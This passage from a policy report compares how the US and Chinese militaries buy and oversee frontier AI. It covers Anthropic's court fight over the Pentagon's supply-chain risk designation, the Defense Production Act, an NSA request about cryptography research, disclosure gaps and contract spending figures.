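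The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint about notice, holding that the Pentagon had told the company promptly and then given it a fair chance to respond. In its brief, Anthropic (2026) said it received a letter on March 4 but did not get the determination, dated March 3, until March 19. A month earlier, the same court had accepted a similar complaint from the Chinese sensor maker Hesai. Section 4713 expressly allows later notice in urgent cases, which helps to explain why Anthropic lost on this point when Hesai had won.

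### Judge Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the law did not authorise the exclusion. She wrote that it does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. She therefore did not need to decide the free speech question. Clearinghouse mistakenly reports in its summary of the case that she thought Anthropic did fit the definition of such a risk.

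Henderson has the stronger argument about "manipulate". Courts often interpret a general term at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and here those items are sabotage, malicious functions and taking data. The majority's reading would cover almost every commercial model, since developers train nearly all of them to refuse something. It could also cover the safeguards OpenAI runs on its classified system.

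The majority's best textual point is that Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law where the older one has "adversary", so the majority can accept Lin's ruling on section 3252 without changing its own. But the phrase determines only who can pose a risk, and an American company might still have to do something underhand to count as one. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

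On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The America First Policy Institute, a research group aligned with Trump, urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*. The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He noted that the full court had overturned rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

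For now, Anthropic cannot supply the Pentagon, and contractors cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work. Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it for other customers. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In the California case, the government responded that the company's revenue and valuation had grown. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had suspended most of the measures. Anthropic's survival therefore shows that a developer can refuse the military when a court acts within weeks, but not that it could have survived if all the measures had stayed in force.

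### Whether a military can depend on such a supplier

The Pentagon's best argument is about reliability in combat. Commanders plan around their equipment, so they need to know beforehand what it will do. If a supplier keeps the right to decide which lawful missions its product may support, commanders have to plan around the supplier's judgment too. During an operation, they might have to argue about the meaning of "mass surveillance" or wait to reach someone at the company.

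Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes a version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that companies may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company becoming essential to military operations and keeping control over lawful uses. At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Katsas and Rao also suggested that AI was unpredictable enough to justify caution, and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

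Anthropic answered that its limits did not give it control over operations. It said that it had never objected to a particular operation or tried to restrict individual uses, and that it had no access to Claude after delivery. It also argued that limits based on a model's known weaknesses make the model more dependable, since a tool that picks the wrong target is also unreliable. On the concern about Claude being a black box, the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model.

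The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from someone else. It also partly supports keeping Claude out of contractors' military systems, where a commander might depend on it without having chosen it. But it does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a company that makes aircraft parts should not use it for payroll. A writer for Lawfare argued that if Hegseth's only concern had been access for all lawful uses, he could have ended the relationship quietly. Amodei had offered to help him do so.

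### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth's other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, went further because the act can force a supplier to deliver, while a designation only excludes one. Under the act, the president can put defense orders ahead of other customers' orders and direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. If a company refuses, the government can ask a court to order it to comply. A willful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The law also let the government requisition property until Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

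The Pentagon could probably order a model that a developer already sells, but it is less clear whether it could also remove the developer's contract terms. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, provided that the supplier treats its customers alike. Anthropic could argue that its two limits were such terms. The government could reply that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery, or point out that the rules let the Commerce Department direct a company to accept the order anyway.

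If the government won that argument, the surveillance limit would end at once, because it was only a contract term and Anthropic would not have to change Claude to remove it.

Forcing a developer to retrain its model would be harder. The same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and a model without its trained refusals is arguably a different product. The law covers accepting and filling orders and does not mention redesigning a product for the government. But the Pentagon could point out that Anthropic already built Claude Gov for government users, which makes customising models look like something it supplies. Anthropic might also argue that forced retraining violates its freedom of speech, because it would have to make Claude express judgments the company rejects.

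No court has had to settle these questions, because the Pentagon never carried out the threat. Even if a court ruled in its favour, the Pentagon would need Anthropic's engineers to do the retraining well. If Amodei was right that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous targeting, the Pentagon could not make it reliable simply by ordering the company to provide it.

### The NSA's request about cryptography

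A more recent case involves a request to pause research rather than a demand to supply a model. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not announce a pause in their joint statement on December 5. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The statement might be a polite refusal or a partial agreement, since the companies could have privately accepted some of the NSA's conditions. The NSA reportedly made a request without threatening a penalty. A better test of a developer's freedom to refuse would be if the agency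 now insisted and the companies still went ahead.

### One request in two systems

To compare the two countries, suppose each one's military asks a developer to remove a limit on using its model for mass surveillance. The American steps below all happened to Anthropic. No public record describes a Chinese developer going through this process, so the Chinese steps combine what the law and past cases show with inferences about how officials would act.

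| Step | United States | China | Status of the Chinese step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | The Pentagon asks Anthropic to allow all lawful uses | A PLA intelligence unit asks a developer to drop its limit | Duty to assist intelligence work documented; the request inferred |
| Negotiation | Three months of emails, with public statements from both sides | Private talks, with no public statement | Secrecy rules documented; the company's silence inferred |
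| Threat | Three days to accept, or face exclusion or compulsion | Officials hint at trouble with approvals, financing or government customers | Officials' leverage documented; its use for this purpose inferred |
| Penalty | Exclusion from Pentagon work, plus wider bans that a court later blocks | Detention of staff for obstruction, or a regulatory fine on other grounds | Both penalties documented; their use against a developer that refuses the PLA inferred |
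| Remedy | Two lawsuits, one won and one lost so far | A complaint to the authorities, with little prospect in court | Right to complain documented; failure in court inferred |
| Result | Anthropic keeps the limit and loses the customer | The developer gives in | Inferred |

The PLA would not need to make this request for an open-weight model. The comparison matters most for models that a developer keeps on its own computers, or for work that needs the developer's engineers.

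If the developer refused, the PLA unit could call this obstruction under the National Intelligence Law, although the law's wording does not make clear whether a refusal would count. Officials would have less need to settle that question if regulators could act against the developer instead, as they did against Alibaba and Ant Group. That campaign did not concern the military, so it is an inference that officials would use the same methods for the PLA.

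The two cases differ most in how the developer can challenge the penalty. Anthropic got its first court order in 17 days, and the government had to defend its reasons in public. The Chinese developer could file a complaint against the intelligence agents, but China's Administrative Litigation Law, which lets companies sue government agencies, excludes acts of state in national defense. A court might hear a challenge to a regulator's fine if the regulator did not mention the PLA when imposing it. The developer would then have to prove to judges, who answer to the same party as the army, that the stated reason was false.

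## What outsiders can see and check in each country

Much of what the public knows about American developers' military work came out because of disputes over it. Anthropic and the Pentagon had to submit emails, policies and an internal memorandum in court when their dispute led to litigation. OpenAI published part of its own contract to defend the deal, employees at rival companies signed an open letter, and reporters sued for documents. All of them had an interest in the outcome, but an opponent could often check what they said, as the government could with Anthropic's description of Claude Gov.

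Outsiders who study Chinese developers rely on procurement notices, company records, occasional leaks and accusations by the US government. Both the accusers and the accused companies have a stake in whether people believe the accusations. The Pentagon is defending its list of Chinese military companies in court, some of the lawmakers who accuse DeepSeek want it on that list, and the companies could lose foreign business. Neither side has yet had to prove in public whether a Chinese developer supplied AI services to the PLA.

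The evidence therefore has different gaps in each country. In the United States, Anthropic's terms are well known because the company went to court, while Google and xAI, which did not challenge the Pentagon, have revealed much less. In China, the best-documented purchases are the small, routine ones that the PLA advertises.

### Warren's questions about the May agreements

The Pentagon has kept most terms of its May 2026 agreements with eight AI companies secret. Senator Warren, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon, complained in a July 6 letter to Hegseth that the Pentagon had ignored earlier requests from Congress for details (Warren, 2026). By then it had disclosed little beyond the phrase "lawful operational use".

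She asked for the full text of all eight agreements, including changes that either side had proposed during negotiations, and asked whether the terms were identical. She also wanted to know:

- whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies wording that it did not offer Anthropic in February
- whether OpenAI's terms on May 1 were the same as those of February 28
- what safeguards the contracts contained on domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons
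- whether the Pentagon uses AI at any stage of selecting targets, and how it checks the results

If the Pentagon gave a competitor the same assurances it had refused Anthropic, it probably objected more to Anthropic than to the assurances. That would fit Judge Lin's finding of retaliation better than the D.C. Circuit's view that the Pentagon was responding to a rejected contract term.

On the same day, Warren (2026) wrote to seven of the eight companies, leaving out OpenAI, which she had questioned in March. She asked each company for its signed agreement. She also asked whether its security-cleared staff could see the military's queries on a classified network, and whether the company could stop a use that crossed a red line or would only learn of it afterwards.

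Warren set a deadline of July 20, but neither Hegseth nor the companies appear to have published a reply. Other sources offer partial answers. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's May deal was the one it had announced in early March, so it presumably includes the March 2 surveillance language. But Axios' sources, cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), said OpenAI and the Pentagon had not formally signed the revision by March 3.

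It is still unclear whether all eight companies have the same safeguards. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals* assumed the other seven had accepted OpenAI's usage terms, but did not cite a contract. The anonymous source who described a human-oversight clause to AP was discussing only one company's agreement.

The Intercept published the largest later disclosure in September, but the only classified-network contract it had received was OpenAI's. Officials had also blacked out descriptions of work added to the 2025 agreements, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

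Even the released pages can be hard to interpret. The Pentagon and OpenAI say the document promising "minimal refusal rates" is a draft, but it wasn't labeled as one, and The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents. A Pentagon official promised to explain how the mistake had happened, then stopped answering the reporters' questions.

### Gaps in American purchasing records

The Pentagon often buys frontier AI through "other transaction" agreements like those of July 2025. The independent journalist Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the government does not list these agreements on USASpending.gov, its main public website for federal spending. Poulson found that hardly anyone had noticed a $3.5 million agreement between OpenAI and Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal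 contract records, dates the agreement to October 2025 and gives its purpose as "AI platform training".

The agreement was in force on March 2, 2026, when OpenAI announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services. The agreement does not show that this statement was false, because Cyber Command is separate from the NSA, though one officer has led both, and training staff is not surveillance. But knowing about it would have helped outsiders judge how far OpenAI was keeping its distance from intelligence work.

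Such records have become harder to find. Until late February 2026, anyone could search the main federal procurement database anonymously. The government then began redirecting visitors to SAM.gov, where they need an account. The records are also open to tampering. Poulson reports that a security researcher exposed a flaw by inserting two fake $1 subcontracts for OpenAI into official databases, where they remained after the researcher told the government.

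The Pentagon has also moved its weapons testing reports behind a login for people with Pentagon identity cards, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The law requires the office that independently reviews new weapons to publish its annual reports online. A defense official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities from the reports. The office had already lost about 74% of its staff after Hegseth ordered cuts. The reports would have been one of the few places for the public to learn that a frontier model had performed badly as part of a major new weapon.

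Freedom of information requests do not always produce the missing information. 404 Media reported in *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* that the Air Force answered one request about a generative AI test with whole pages of redactions.

### What the PLA publishes and withholds

The PLA is more open than the Pentagon in one respect. Its award notices name the winner and often give the price and the closest rival bids. The Pentagon named its eight suppliers in May but did not say what it would pay them.

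However, PLA notices can be vague about the product. Project titles often use the Chinese word *mou*, meaning "a certain", in place of a name. For example, McFaul and colleagues list a ground control simulator for "a certain type of UAV". They also describe a contract worth almost $700,000 that a defense university won in November 2023 for the "design and verification of a certain model algorithm". The algorithm's purpose isn't clear from the title.

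The notices leave out classified and invitation-only contracts, so outsiders might see a developer's first small job but not its later, more valuable ones. Company records are of limited help because many suppliers have complex or hidden ownership.

Foreigners have also lost some access to Chinese data. In 2023, the Shanghai financial data company Wind cut off some overseas clients from its business registration records. The same year, China widened its counter-espionage law to cover more documents and data related to national security, which made it riskier for people in China to help foreign researchers.

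Research on PLA purchasing continued despite these restrictions, since the House committees could still cite records from as late as May 2026. But if notices about a developer stop appearing, researchers may not be able to tell whether the PLA has stopped buying its products or has only stopped publishing the notices.

### Georgetown's comparison of purchases in 2020

An earlier Georgetown study compared the two militaries' AI purchases directly. Konaev, Fedasiuk and colleagues (2023), in *U.S. and Chinese Military AI Purchases*, used procurement records that both had published between April and November 2020. They looked for purchases in seven areas:

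- intelligent and autonomous vehicles
- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance
- predictive maintenance and logistics
- information and electronic warfare
- simulation and training
- command and control
- automatic target recognition

The dataset contained 300 American contracts and 119 Chinese ones. The two militaries gave similar attention to similar uses of AI, especially autonomous vehicles and tools for intelligence and surveillance. Neither seemed to be buying much AI for command and control, but the researchers warned that their methods might have missed such purchases.

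Both militaries spread their contracts widely. The American contracts went to 249 suppliers and the Chinese ones to 102, an average of about 1.2 contracts per supplier in each country. Universities won 14% of the Chinese contracts and 3% of the American ones.

The researchers urged caution about these results because many purchases did not fit any of the seven areas and the COVID-19 pandemic was disrupting supply chains at the time. They also wrote that any comparison must account for the two countries' "vastly different" military bureaucracies, defense industries and procurement systems. The difference between 300 and 119 contracts might reflect how much each military published rather than how much it bought.

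The same caution applies to a 2021 study that estimated the PLA was investing about as much in AI as the US military. The study came from CSET, the Georgetown research center behind both comparisons. The 2020 purchases also came before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of how either military deals with today's frontier developers.

### Why $535.5 million and $800 million are not comparable

More recent figures look easier to compare. Georgetown's 2,090 PLA award notices with stated prices total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. The four American agreements of 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million, or $200 million each. The average American ceiling is about 780 times the average Chinese contract price. A reader might conclude that the Pentagon depends far more on its AI companies than the PLA does.

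| | PLA award notices, 2023–2024 | Four American agreements, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Many kinds of AI-related goods and services | AI prototypes |
| Suppliers | State-owned companies, universities and private companies | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI |
| Usual headline total | $535.5 million | $800 million |
| What that total measures | Stated contract values | The most the Pentagon could order |
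| Known commitment at signing | $535.5 million, if the stated values were firm | About $8 million |
| Main omissions | 767 notices without prices; classified and other nonpublic purchases | Later orders; separate agreements with the same developers |

The total reported for the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenAI is a ceiling, which the Pentagon would reach only if it exercised every option in all four (Breaking Defense, *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, 2025). The official notice of the July awards, the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), shows that the Pentagon initially committed $1,999,998 each to Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase. AIQ Phase is presumably xAI's contracting company, because xAI was the third winner announced that day. OpenAI had received the same initial commitment in June.

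The four commitments total about $8 million, or 1% of the combined ceiling. The PLA total is about 67 times as large as that $8 million, although the average American commitment is still almost eight times the average Chinese contract.

But the Pentagon may eventually have spent more than $8 million. According to HigherGov, the potential value of OpenAI's agreement had risen by only one dollar, to $1,999,999, by March 31, 2026. Yet documents The Intercept obtained show that the Pentagon had expanded the project by then. The extra work may have added almost nothing to the price, or the payments may appear in another record. The $3.5 million from Cyber Command came under a separate agreement.

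The Chinese total is also incomplete. If the 767 notices without prices were for contracts of average size, the total would rise to about $732 million. Those contracts may have been smaller than average, because research institutions' contracts were smaller than most and 36% of them had no stated price. They may also have been larger, because the PLA might withhold prices for some large or sensitive purchases. The value of secret contracts in either country cannot be estimated from public records.

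The two totals also cover different markets. The PLA figure includes drones, data services and hardware, while the American figure covers only frontier developers. A comparable American total would have to include companies like Palantir and Anduril, whose Army agreements have a combined ceiling of $30 billion. The published evidence contains no figure for sales to the PLA by Chinese frontier developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the comparison can't be limited to frontier developers in both countries.

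Even complete spending figures would not show which military depends more on its AI companies, because a PLA unit could rely heavily on a DeepSeek model it downloaded for free, and the Pentagon could pay a developer a lot of money and still replace it within months. A better measure would be how much military work would stop if a developer withdrew its help, but neither military publishes this.

### Which disclosures would help most

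The US government holds much of the evidence that would improve the comparison, including some about China. It could publish what it has paid under each agreement with an American developer, along with the clauses on oversight and prohibited uses. It could also identify the AI service that Alibaba allegedly provided to the PLA and the unit that received it, or release a contract supporting the State Department official's claims about DeepSeek. Some of this might expose intelligence sources, but naming a product and a customer would reveal less than releasing the full intelligence file.

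Evidence about Alibaba or DeepSeek, from American files or PLA award notices, would probably help the most, because the claim that they directly supply the PLA is still an allegation, while public records show that American developers supply the Pentagon.

A bill before the US Senate would require some AI companies to report more to the Pentagon, but not to the public. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed it in October 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million would have to disclose who can access their models' weights and report cases where a model evaded its safeguards. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as a theft of weights, and would have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still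 accurate.

These reports would mainly cover the developers' security and their models' behavior, so they would reveal little about how the military uses the models. The bill's reach might also depend on how officials value a contract. Each July 2025 agreement would pass the $100 million threshold if officials counted its ceiling, but not if they counted only the initial commitment.

Public scrutiny has probably changed one contract already. On March 2, 2026, two days after OpenAI published part of its agreement, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which later helped The Intercept obtain the contract documents, argued that the text did not protect OpenAI's red lines. OpenAI announced its new surveillance language the same day, saying the change would make its principles as clear as possible. The company may already have been negotiating the change, so the timing does not prove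 that critics caused it.

Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) after the revision, "I'm not confident in the language at all." Carson co-founded a political group that campaigns for AI safety regulation and gets some of its money from Anthropic.

Congress has had less visible effect on the contracts. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published her questions to OpenAI on March 23, three weeks after the company announced the new language. Her July letters have led to no known revision. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defense officials in September about possible AI errors in military operations, but that letter concerned the military's conduct more than its contracts.

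Judges saw much more of Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon than Warren did, but even Judge Lin's ruling in the company's favor did not change a contract. In China, no independent body is known to have examined a contract between a frontier developer and the PLA, let alone changed one.
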